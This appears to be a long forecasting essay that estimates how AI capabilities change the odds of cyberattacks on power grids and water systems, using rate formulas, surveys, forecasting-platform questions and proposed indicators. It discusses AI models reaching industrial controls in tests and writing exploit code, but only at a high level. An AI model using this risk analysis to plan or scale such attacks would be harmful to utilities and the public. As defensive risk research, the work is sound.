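Test results most strongly support raising the odds that attackers reach OT, because AI models have moved from an initial foothold to industrial controls in both simulated and physical networks. However, none of the tests clearly included active defenders, and the real attempt in Monterrey failed.

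The evidence is weakest for the last factor. Booz Allen's models made equipment move, but that is easier than working out how to wreck a particular plant. Attackers already needed little help to cause crude effects, such as locking operators out of a pump.

### When a faster step changes little

Suppose a team needs 12 months to prepare an attack on a grid and spends two of them writing software (these numbers are invented). If AI makes writing the software ten times faster, the preparation still takes 10.2 months, and the team can make about 18% more attempts. Even if the software took no time, the team could make only 20% more. The steps that stay slow limit the benefit of speeding up the others, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

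The 18% also assumes that the team attacks as often as it can. If its government would order an attack only during a war, faster preparation adds no attacks in peacetime, though it might let the team hit more targets once a war starts. If access is the constraint, attackers whose model writes tools in minutes may still need someone to carry them into the plant, as Stuxnet's makers did. Physical engineering can also be the constraint. Attackers who open breakers faster will still cause only a short blackout if crews can close them by hand.

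Gains multiply when AI improves several factors together. If it doubles the number of capable actors, increases their attempts by half and doubles their chance of reaching OT, the rate becomes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times as high, even though the chance of a physical effect hasn't changed. No chance of success can exceed 100%, so an attacker who already reaches OT 60% of the time can improve by at most two-thirds.

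### A formula for the adjustment

A forecaster can combine these considerations in one line:

λ' = λ × [1 + f(m − 1)] × d

Here λ is the annual rate without AI's help and λ' is the rate with it. The share of potential attacks limited by skill or labour is f, and m is AI's multiplier on those attacks. The factor d represents better defence, where 1 means no improvement and 0.8 means defenders prevent a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The bracket is a weighted average in which a share 1 − f of attacks continues at the old rate and a share f happens m times as often.

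Take λ = 0.2, which gives the familiar 18%, and suppose that m = 6 and d = 1. If f = 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The rate rises to 0.3 a year and the annual probability to 26%. If f = 0.3, the bracket is 2.5, the rate is 0.5 and the probability is 39%. Better defence lowers these figures:

| Share limited by skill or labour | d = 1 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1 | 26% | 21% | 16% |
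| f = 0.3 | 39% | 33% | 26% |

In the bottom right corner, defenders prevent 40% of attacks, but the risk is still higher than before AI. To cancel AI's effect, they would have to prevent a third of attacks if f = 0.1 and 60% if f = 0.3.

The result depends on f and m only through f(m − 1), so m = 16 with f = 0.1 gives the same 39% as m = 6 with f = 0.3. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about how powerful AI is and still arrive at the same forecast.

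The starting rate should come from years before AI could have made much difference. The three Ukrainian blackouts behind the 18% all happened by October 2022, so using that figure carries little risk of counting AI's effect twice. A base rate for water-system attacks that includes 2026 is riskier, because AI may already have contributed to that year's attacks.

### Why should f be larger for small utilities?

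To disrupt a small waterworks with an exposed controller, an attacker has to recognise the device, learn how it works and spend time on a target that few people have heard of. AI helps with all of this. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint put the price of custom work against a single victim at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He was speaking loosely, since Forescout spent more than $500 on the final stage of adapting one attack. But rare equipment did protect small utilities when learning about it took more effort than the target was worth. The attackers this deterred included activists and minor criminals, who are numerous and have less reason than a government to fear military retaliation.

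A regional grid has more defenders, and the attackers able to black it out mostly work for states that already employ experts. The limits are clearest for the most extreme attacks. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, a disruption four orders of magnitude larger than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Such an attack would cause 700 million person-days without power, while the 2015 Ukrainian attack cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or about 56,000 customer-days, which gives a ratio of about 12,000.

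GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible. Attackers would need an organisation able to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looked easier, and a blackout on the scale of Ukraine's would be easier still, so f should rise as the event gets smaller.

Suppose f is 0.5 for small exposed utilities and 0.05 for a regional grid, with m = 6 and d = 1 for both. AI then multiplies the rate for the utilities by 3.5 and the rate for the grid by 1.25. If both rates start at 0.2, the annual probabilities would be 50% for the utilities and 22% for the grid.

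But f doesn't keep rising as targets get easier. A novice could attack a controller without AI if anyone can reach it and its password is the factory default. What limits such attacks is a lack of people who want to carry them out, and war provided that motive in the 2026 campaign against American water systems. For the weakest targets, AI may increase the number of sites in each campaign more than the number of campaigns.

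### SaferAI's model of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to quantify uplift. It models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then assuming attackers have a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. It then uses repeated random sampling to combine these estimates into a range for annual damage in dollars.

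Two of the nine scenarios involve a leading state hacking organisation sabotaging an American electricity company. Even the smaller company has about 500,000 customers. In both scenarios, expected damage rose with the AI of late 2025. The estimates for the larger company were based on the assumption that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated intrusions, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. AI attracted more new attackers to large companies than to small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large companies.

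Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than human experts, estimated AI's effect in both infrastructure scenarios. It simulated five experts for eight of the nine scenarios, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. Nine human experts worked on the remaining scenario, ransomware against small businesses. When Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on that scenario, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as large.

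In two other scenarios, late-2025 AI oddly reduced the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very costly attacks from the average. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their model is useful for showing where AI might act, but a forecaster shouldn't take a value of m from it.

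They also identify a problem that affects the formula above. If amateurs have never tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. A forecaster has to add a separate rate for entirely new kinds of attacker. An extra 0.02 a year, for example, would raise the rate in the f = 0.1 case from 0.3 to 0.32 and the probability from 26% to 27%.

### Expert and platform forecasts

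The clearest published figures for AI's effect are about computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). From July 2025 to January 2026, 17 to 21 people answered each round. They estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, first assuming no further progress in AI, and then assuming that a freely available model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, write the most powerful kind of attack code.

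The median expert's probability rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's from about 5% to 15%. In annual rates, these are increases by factors of 4.2 and 3.2. These factors correspond to the whole adjustment in the formula, including f and d, so they should not be used as values of m.

The worm figures are probably too high for a regional grid. Respondents broadly agreed that writing the attack code was the main obstacle to a major worm, so removing that obstacle would enable many attackers at once. GovAI found no such obstacle to a catastrophic blackout. On the other hand, the survey came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing attack code than earlier models. The median respondents did not expect the assumed capability until around 2030, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

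Forecasting platforms have asked about infrastructure more directly. The closest match is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which was open from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. It covered 19 large countries and counted only attacks that made substantial use of AI and were attributed to a state or a group with state ties. Its 67 participants gave a final forecast of 4%, and the question resolved as "No".

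The 4% was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed, when almost no time remained, so doubling it doesn't give an annual probability. The threshold for disruption was low. A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss, for example, would have met it. Iranian-affiliated attackers had probably passed that threshold in the United States by then, which suggests that the missing condition was public evidence that AI was used.

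An older question on the forecasting site Metaculus set a much higher threshold. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

Other forecasting questions do not mention AI. In December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 6% chance of a Russian cyberattack causing physical damage or casualties at energy or transport infrastructure in a NATO country within 18 months, or about 4% a year. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* ended at 11%, but an accusation depends as much on political decisions as on hacking.

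The difference between two platforms' forecasts doesn't show AI's effect, because their questions differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect would require the same people to forecast the same event under two assumptions about AI, as in the worm survey. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used several scenarios for AI progress, and its respondents thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. That result covers many kinds of harm, so it can't be used as a forecast for infrastructure attacks.

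### Has AI ended the scarcity of industrial expertise?

Some specialists think AI has removed industrial systems' main protection. Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that the new models could guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things". Harry Thomas of Frenos said plants could no longer count on their equipment being obscure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* goes furthest, arguing that a model able to attack infrastructure from start to finish could be a weapon comparable to nuclear arms, and possibly easier to acquire.

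If they are right, f and m are both large, and severe attacks should become more common along with mild ones. The laboratory tests support part of this view. But most of the people making the argument sell protection, and the step from operating unfamiliar equipment to destroying it is largely untested. The comparison with nuclear weapons also assumes that one success can be repeated across many different plants, which GovAI sees as the difficult part.

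A second group accepts that AI speeds attackers up but doubts that it changes what they do. Specialists quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say that AI reduces the time and knowledge needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explained that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Alspach that AI mainly increases the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks". Most national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also saw the danger in scale and speed, not in new kinds of attack.

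This view fits the real cases better than any other. It implies a moderate m and more incidents of the kinds already on record, mostly in class 2. Its weakness is that it describes what attackers have done so far, and the models they use keep improving.

### Organisations, politics and retaliation

A third position is that technical skill was never the main constraint. GovAI argues that the states most capable of a catastrophic grid attack may already have what they need, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation holds them back in peacetime. If so, better tools would have an unclear effect on the risk. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, similarly says in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly.

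The wartime timing of Russian and Iranian disruption supports this position, which implies a small f for severe attacks. The position is less reassuring about criminals and activists, because the threat of military retaliation hardly deters them. If AI gives these groups abilities that only states used to have, deterrence will restrain a smaller share of those able to attack.

### Do defenders gain as much?

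Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology survey considered this AI's biggest opportunity. Wieczorek gives an example that applies especially to utilities. A town may depend on equipment of which only 12 units exist in the world, too few for any company to design protection for. AI agents could make it affordable to write that protection.

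Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help attackers write attack code and software companies write patches, but to do much less to get users to install those patches. They therefore expect better models to favour attackers for the first two weeks to three months. Later, defenders could gain because companies can use AI to remove flaws before selling a product. In one test, Mythos produced working attack code for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

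Both effects are slower in OT, where patches wait for planned outages and owners seldom replace equipment. Because patching is slow, attackers also gain less from speed in OT than in offices. If attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly patched flaw and now need one, an office that installs the patch after 100 days is exposed for 99 days instead of 70, an increase of 41%. A plant that waits a year for its next outage was already exposed for 335 days, so the rise to 364 is an increase of only 9%.

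*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that if the best AI needs a great deal of computing power, defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. For American water systems, the cost of looking for weaknesses seems manageable. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full attempt on a practice network. At that price, one attempt on each of the country's 152,000 public water systems would cost about $13 million. Real systems would need more than one attempt, but paying engineers to fix the weaknesses the models find would be the larger expense.

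Some fixes don't require AI. A utility can take a controller off the internet or change its password this week. If enough utilities do so in response to the July attacks, d could fall quickly for the easiest targets. For older equipment inside large plants, a value of d close to 1 is more realistic for the coming year.

### Averaging over the views

Each view implies values for f, m and d, and therefore a probability. A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can average the probabilities, weighting each by how believable its view seems. The table does this for blackouts caused through grid controls, starting from λ = 0.2. All the weights and values are illustrative.

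| View | Weight | f | m | d | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes the scarcity of expertise | 20% | 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 39% |
| AI speeds up the use of old weaknesses | 25% | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| Organisational and political limits dominate | 40% | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 22% |
| Defenders gain as much | 15% | 0.3 | 6 | 0.4 | 18% |

The weighted average is 26%. The political view gets the most weight because one Russian military unit caused all three blackouts in the base rate, and the Russian government's decisions explain their timing better than the unit's skills do. Someone who gave the first view 50% of the weight and reduced the others in proportion would get 31%. Large disagreements about AI can therefore produce fairly similar forecasts for the coming year, but the forecaster should publish the range from 18% to 39% next to the average.

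For small exposed utilities, f should be higher in every row. If f is 0.2 for the political view and 0.6 for the other three, the same weights and starting rate give 37%.

The average can't correct a mistake that all the rows share. The formula treats its inputs as independent, but a profitable attack attracts imitators, and a costly one leads defenders to spend more. A commenter on SaferAI's post about its method, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, argued that experts allow for such reactions when asked directly for the final probability. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. It conceded that it had not compared the two approaches, and it has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

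It makes sense to do both. For example, if several experts who have not seen the table put the probability of a blackout at 35%, the forecaster can average that with the 26% to get about 30%, then ask the experts which row of the table they would change.

The weights should also change as evidence arrives, though a single year provides little. A year without a blackout would lower the first view's weight from 20% to 16%, and a year with at least one would raise it to 30%.

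## Which indicators would show that the rate has really changed?

If the rate of blackouts caused through grid controls doubled, a forecaster who counted only blackouts would need about 45 years to detect the change reliably. A count of all attacks with physical effects could show a doubling within a few months, but not whether AI had caused it. Forecasters therefore need earlier and more specific indicators, and most figures that make headlines are poor indicators.

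### How long does it take to notice a doubling?

Suppose a forecaster knows the old rate and wants a rule for deciding whether it has doubled. The rule should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the rate hasn't changed, and should detect a real doubling about 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the rule's power.

For independent events, this takes a period in which the old rate would produce about nine events. The forecaster raises the alarm at 15 or more. When the average is nine, chance alone produces at least 15 events about 4% of the time. When the average is 18, it does so 79% of the time. Larger changes show up much sooner:

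| Change in rate | Events expected at the old rate | Alarm at | Time needed at 0.2 a year | Time needed at 64.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 9 | 15 | 45 years | 7 weeks |
| Tripling | 3 | 7 | 15 years | 17 days |
| Tenfold rise | 0.3 | 2 | 18 months | 2 days |

The rate of 0.2 a year is the rounded base rate for blackouts caused through grid controls, and 64.5 is the average yearly number of known attacks with physical effects from 2022 to 2025. The times in the last column are too short in practice, because many attacks take months to become public. The forecaster also has to know the old rate, and estimating it from an earlier period of the same length roughly doubles the number of expected events needed, to about 18 in each period.

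Two grid blackouts within 18 months would be about 22 times as likely if the rate had risen tenfold as if it had not changed. That is strong evidence, but a tenfold rise is improbable to begin with. A forecaster who had given it a 2% chance would raise that to 31% after the two blackouts.

Clustering makes all these times longer. If the variance of the counts is twice the mean, the forecaster needs about twice as many expected events, which takes 90 years for blackouts and 15 weeks for the broad count. The effect is much larger for counts of sites. In the earlier invented example, one campaign every two years hits 100 sites, an average of 50 sites a year. Detecting a doubling would take nine campaigns, or 18 years, but a forecaster who treated the sites as independent would expect to detect it in about nine weeks.

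Real sites are often linked in this way. The water companies, for example, had similar setups installed by contractors. Umbelino (2026) writes in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study for the security company Bitsight, that across industry in general, an installer's mistake at one site is probably present at every other site where the same firm worked.

### Using more frequent events as early warnings

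Because severe attacks are rare, forecasters have to watch for the steps that precede them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers get into operational technology (OT) 20 times a year and that one intrusion in 100 leads to a blackout. The blackout rate would be 0.2 a year. Forecasters could detect a doubling of intrusions in about five months.

The number of intrusions tracks the risk of a blackout only while about one in 100 intrusions leads to one. If AI let unskilled attackers get into four times as many plants, but only one in 400 of those intrusions led to a blackout, the risk would not change. If AI helped existing intruders understand the plants they were already in, the risk could rise while the number of intrusions stayed flat. It is safer to track several steps of an attack, such as break-ins, study of the industrial process, and mild physical effects.

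Only specialists can see some of these steps, and sometimes they see them too late for an early warning. The SANS Institute, summarising Dragos's findings for 2025, notes that companies discovered many incidents only after their operations had suffered.

A good indicator has a high likelihood ratio, meaning it is much more probable if AI has raised the rate than if it hasn't. It is also available quickly and hard for attackers, companies and agencies to inflate. No candidate does well on all three criteria. The strongest evidence about AI would usually take months of investigation to gather, and the figures available every week provide very little.

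### Signs worth waiting for

The strongest sign would be a low-skilled group changing an industrial process in a way that required understanding it. Before AI, people with that knowledge were mostly engineers or worked for states. Investigators would have to establish both that the group lacked skill and that the attack required this knowledge. Umbelino reports that in March 2026 Jordan said it had stopped an attempt to spoil its wheat reserve by manipulating the temperature in its silos. That attempt was specific to the process, but Jordan attributed it to Iran, so it is weak evidence of what amateurs can do. *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) describes waves of cyberattacks on refrigerators across Europe. Those would count only if amateurs carried them out and needed to know how the cooling worked, since anyone who reaches an unprotected control panel can switch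 off a refrigerator.

States can also fake this sign by posing as amateurs. The SANS Institute reports that capable attackers have posed as activists to confuse investigators.

Shorter preparation would also be informative, because AI should reduce the time needed to write tools and study manuals. But preparation could also get shorter for other reasons, including practice. Dragos tracks a group, SYLVANITE, that specialises in breaking in and then hands its access to others. An attacker who receives access this way seems to have prepared quickly, even if the whole operation took as long as before. Forecasters should therefore measure from the first entry by anyone, and compare only attacks of similar difficulty. This indicator will lag, since investigators may need months to date the first entry.

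A third sign would be one small group disrupting equipment from many manufacturers, because each new product used to take time to learn. The US warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers originally concerned Rockwell Automation controllers, and Tenable notes that the July update added Siemens and Schneider Electric. But attacking many brands can take less skill than it seems to. Umbelino points out that more than 500 manufacturers build controllers around one shared piece of software, so an attacker who learns it can attack many brands. The size of the group also matters, because a large state team could learn several products at once without AI.

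An AI-executed intrusion that reached operational technology (OT) would show that the laboratory results carry over to real networks. The attempt at Monterrey's water utility failed, and no later case has been publicly confirmed. Logs backed by the victim's own evidence would be hard to fake. But such an intrusion would be only moderate evidence that the rate has changed, because the same attack might have been possible without AI.

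Physical effects at a well-defended site would be worrying if the attackers had to cross a separated and monitored network, because simple methods should fail there. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the July attackers targeted some organisations with mature security programmes, but this doesn't establish that those organisations suffered physical effects. Nor does it show that the attackers had to cross such a network, since even a careful utility can have an unrecorded cellular modem installed by a contractor. If a leading state was responsible for an attack that did meet both conditions, AI would still be only one possible explanation.

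### Why doubled vulnerability counts say little

The number of newly disclosed software flaws can mislead as an indicator, even though the counts are large, free and updated daily. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. The increase comes mainly from researchers and companies now using AI to search for flaws.

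Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number disclosed. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and KIberblick reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that researchers had found with AI. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

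A steady share is only partly reassuring, because 1.4% of a larger total is a larger number of exploited flaws. Several lists record an increase:

- VulnCheck had 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck (2026) reported 884 for all of 2025.
- CISA's list grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while disclosures rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
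- Google counted 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is a pace about two-thirds higher.

Garrity concluded from the first half of the year that AI's impact had been "real but modest". At that point, attackers were exploiting about 200 flaws within a month of publication, the same as in the two previous years. However, if VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, the number of exploited flaws it records each month has more than doubled since the end of June, when its total was 495.

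Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Faster attackers may not explain all of this fall. When the number of new flaws surges, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, so the typical exploited flaw is younger even if nobody works faster.

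These figures have little to do with industrial equipment such as pumps and breakers. A third of the flaws in Garrity's data affected software for publishing websites. Hinton also cites a warning from Talos, Cisco's research unit, that CISA's list counts distinct flaws rather than attacks, so it misses attackers' reuse of the same flaw against many victims. Counts of industrial flaws are also a poor guide to the rate of attacks. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* reports that disclosures of flaws in industrial control systems almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet known attacks with physical effects fell by 25% in 2025.

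Many attackers don't need a flaw. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that hackers are getting into water systems without using complex flaws. The April warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers also described no previously unknown flaws, according to VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs*.

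Disclosures could soon fall again, which would be equally uninformative. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. It compares the surge to the rise in discoveries of an earlier type of flaw, which researchers first recognised in 2000 and found most often in 2005. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations clearing their backlogs also raise the count.

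### Other figures that are easy to inflate

The count of published attack code has the same weakness as the count of disclosures, since anyone can add to it in minutes. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public examples and write-ups by mid-August, a pace roughly 40% above 2025's. But fake examples written by AI are now common, and the usual reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no attack code.

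AI-written scripts from real attacks, such as those that the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described in August, are better evidence that attackers use AI, but they provide little information about how much AI adds to attackers' capabilities.

The number of official advisories depends on how agencies choose to publish. Between April and the end of July 2026, American agencies issued a warning, an update and two further notices about what may have been a single campaign. Activists' claims are even weaker evidence that the rate of attacks has changed. A forecaster can use all these figures to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't revise a probability because they have risen.

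### Are more controllers exposed to the internet?

The number of industrial devices exposed to the internet has barely changed, despite years of warnings. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 134,000 worldwide in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States. Bitsight, which uses a different method, found about 180,000 a month in 2025, with no clear trend. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that hacking campaigns and disclosures have hardly reduced the number.

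A rise of 4% over about two years is too small to trust because the device count is uncertain. In August Censys (2026) removed some devices from its count because they were probably not real industrial equipment, which probably explains why Cybersecurity Dive reports 138,000 devices for the same period. Growth since 2024 would be 7% using that figure. Some of the apparent devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Real devices often change their internet address, so a scanner may count one device several times.

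Counts differ even more between scanners. In an older comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center, one service detected 54,770 devices using a common industrial protocol, while another detected about 6,300. Forecasters should therefore measure change over time using figures from a single scanner.

Exposure of particular equipment can change faster than total exposure. VPN Central cites a Censys count from earlier in 2026 of 5,219 exposed Rockwell devices, including 3,891 in the United States. On 30 July, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reported 4,148, including 2,945 in the United States. If the two searches were comparable, US exposure fell by 24%. Owners may have acted on the April warning. The July attackers also disconnected some controllers, but they targeted only about 100 systems, too few to explain a drop of more than 900.

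The remaining devices may be harder to protect. About 70% of the exposed devices worldwide are on consumer or mobile networks, where registration records often name the telephone company rather than the owner, so someone who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to warn the utility that runs it.

Exposure data can rule out greater exposure as the explanation for a large rise in attacks. If attacks doubled while exposure rose by 4%, attackers must have become more numerous, more active or more successful, though the data cannot show whether AI was the cause.

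### Updating on the 2026 water campaign

The campaign against American water systems is the largest piece of evidence that the rate may have changed. To use it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely such a campaign was with and without help from AI. An illustrative judgement might put the chance at 30% without that help and 50% with it, which corresponds to AI nearly doubling the rate of such campaigns.

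The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. If the forecaster previously gave a 40% chance that AI had this effect, the odds were 40:60, or about 0.67. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of about 1.11, which is a probability of 53%.

The forecast changes less. The chance of a campaign in a given year of war was 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50%, or 38%, before this one, and it is 41% with the new weights. Even a dramatic event should change a forecast only slightly if it was fairly likely under both hypotheses.

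The answer depends on the two estimates. If they are 40% and 50%, the 40% prior rises only to 45%, but if they are 20% and 60%, it rises to 67%. The campaign's effects are evidence against the higher figure, since exposed controllers were easy to disrupt without AI. SecureWorld's *Over 100 US Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) also reports that, as of late August, CISA believed none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

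A forecaster should make this update only once, because the spring disruption, the July wave, CISA's total and the later research on CyberAv3ngers probably all concern the same group. Updating separately on each of the four, with the same ratio of 1.7, would count one campaign four times and raise the probability to 84%.

### How can AI's effect be separated from the war's?

The estimates of 30% and 50% both assume that the war had already begun. The record before 2026 suggested about a 4% chance that Iranian attackers would cause a physical effect in a given year. A forecaster who compared that peacetime figure with, say, 20% for a world with AI uplift would get a likelihood ratio of 5 and a probability of 77%, but most of the increase would be due to the war.

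Attackers gained a motive and better AI tools at almost the same time. If the war made a campaign 90% likely without AI uplift and 95% likely with it, the campaign would be very weak evidence of AI uplift, raising the 40% prior only to 41%.

Comparing this campaign with other wartime campaigns can help separate the two causes. CyberAv3ngers' 2023 campaign against American waterworks began soon after the start of the war in Gaza, when AI models were much weaker at hacking. The 2026 campaign involved more kinds of equipment and caused more disruption. AI could explain the difference, but so could longer preparation or direct war between the United States and Iran. Including more wars would strengthen the comparison, especially wars in which the attackers had similar motives but different access to AI.

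Comparing different kinds of site within one war is more promising. War should increase attacks both on easy sites, such as those with factory passwords, and on equally exposed sites with unusual equipment. AI should mainly increase attacks on the sites with unusual equipment, which attackers have to study first.

In an invented example, attacks on easy sites rise from 10 to 30 and attacks on unusual ones from 10 to 60. Attacks on easy sites tripled, so the war can account for a tripling at the unusual sites too. The remaining factor of two may be due to AI. But the counts are so small that, even if all the attacks were independent, the true factor could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 5.3, and clustering would widen the range. Attackers might also have turned to unusual equipment because owners had taken the common kind off the internet.

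CyberAv3ngers controlled at least one of its servers by January 2024, and Umbelino reports that by 2025 the group had moved on to custom malware for industrial devices. AI tools that appeared in 2026 could explain why it prepared for a new family of equipment roughly every month that spring, but not the skills it already had. To test this, researchers could use the group's servers to estimate how quickly it prepared for new equipment before and after it gained better tools.

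The end of the war would provide another test. A fall in attacks to their earlier level would suggest that the wartime motive was the main cause of the increase. If attacks stayed high, AI uplift would become a more plausible explanation, though a group may also keep using the tools and experience it has already gained.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Forecasters should choose thresholds before they see the data, because almost any year contains something alarming. If six indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, at least one will go off in about a quarter of years even if nothing has changed. Forecasters should define each indicator just as carefully. The total reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) counts targets, so it could not trigger a threshold for physical effects.

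If an indicator doesn't reach its threshold, that is also some evidence that the rate hasn't changed. Suppose an AI-executed intrusion into OT has a 45% chance of coming to light within a year if AI has raised the rate, and a 15% chance if it hasn't. If we start with a 40% probability that AI has raised the rate, one confirmed case would increase it to 67%, and a year without one would lower it to 30%.

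The thresholds and likelihood ratios below are illustrative judgements. Each revision starts from a 40% probability that AI has roughly doubled the rate of attacks with physical effects. If one campaign meets several thresholds, the forecaster should use only the largest revision.

| Indicator | Threshold | Data source | Likelihood ratio and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled groups causing process-specific effects | Two groups without state support in 12 months | Published investigations | 4, to 73% |
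| AI-executed intrusion into OT | One case, confirmed by logs and the victim | AI companies, security firms, victims | 3, to 67% |
| Shorter preparation | Median under one month in five comparable attacks | Published investigations | 2, to 57% |
| One small group, many manufacturers | Effects on four brands with no shared software in 12 months | Agency warnings, security firms | 2, to 57% |
| Effects at well-defended sites | Two sites with separated, monitored networks in 12 months | Agencies, victims | 2, to 57% |
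| All attacks with physical effects | More than 89 in a year | Waterfall's annual list | 1.2, to 44% |
| Advisories, disclosed flaws, AI-written scripts, activists' claims | None | Agencies, vulnerability databases, social media | 1, no revision |

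## How have past forecasts fared, and how should new ones be scored?

Many of the best-known predictions about cyberattacks on infrastructure gave no date or threshold, so nobody can say whether they were right. Waterfall's dated predictions were mostly too high. On forecasting platforms, crowds have usually given low probabilities to attacks that didn't happen, which is only weak evidence of skill.

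### Thirty years of "electronic Pearl Harbor"

In June 1996, CIA director John Deutch warned that hackers could launch an "electronic Pearl Harbor" against vital American information systems. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* gives this as the earliest public use of the phrase. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, was using a version of it by 2006, according to Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, and used one again in a 2010 book.

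Leon Panetta has warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" for at least 15 years. A congressman quoted the warning in February 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reports that he repeated it as defense secretary in October 2012, and C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) reports that he had since done so again. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), he worries that AI will help adversaries turn off the lights and disable the backup systems too.

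A warning that something "could" happen can't be proved wrong. Deutch's warning would be equally true if the attack came in 1997, in 2050 or never. Michael Hayden, another former CIA director, went further and told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured". But he added, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." An attack on that scale would confirm his prediction, but it can never be proved false because he set no deadline.

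Lawson, a scholar of these scenarios, argues that officials use them to motivate a response. That purpose is legitimate, and a warning may prevent the event it describes by leading utilities to fix their systems, but forecasters cannot score warnings of this kind.

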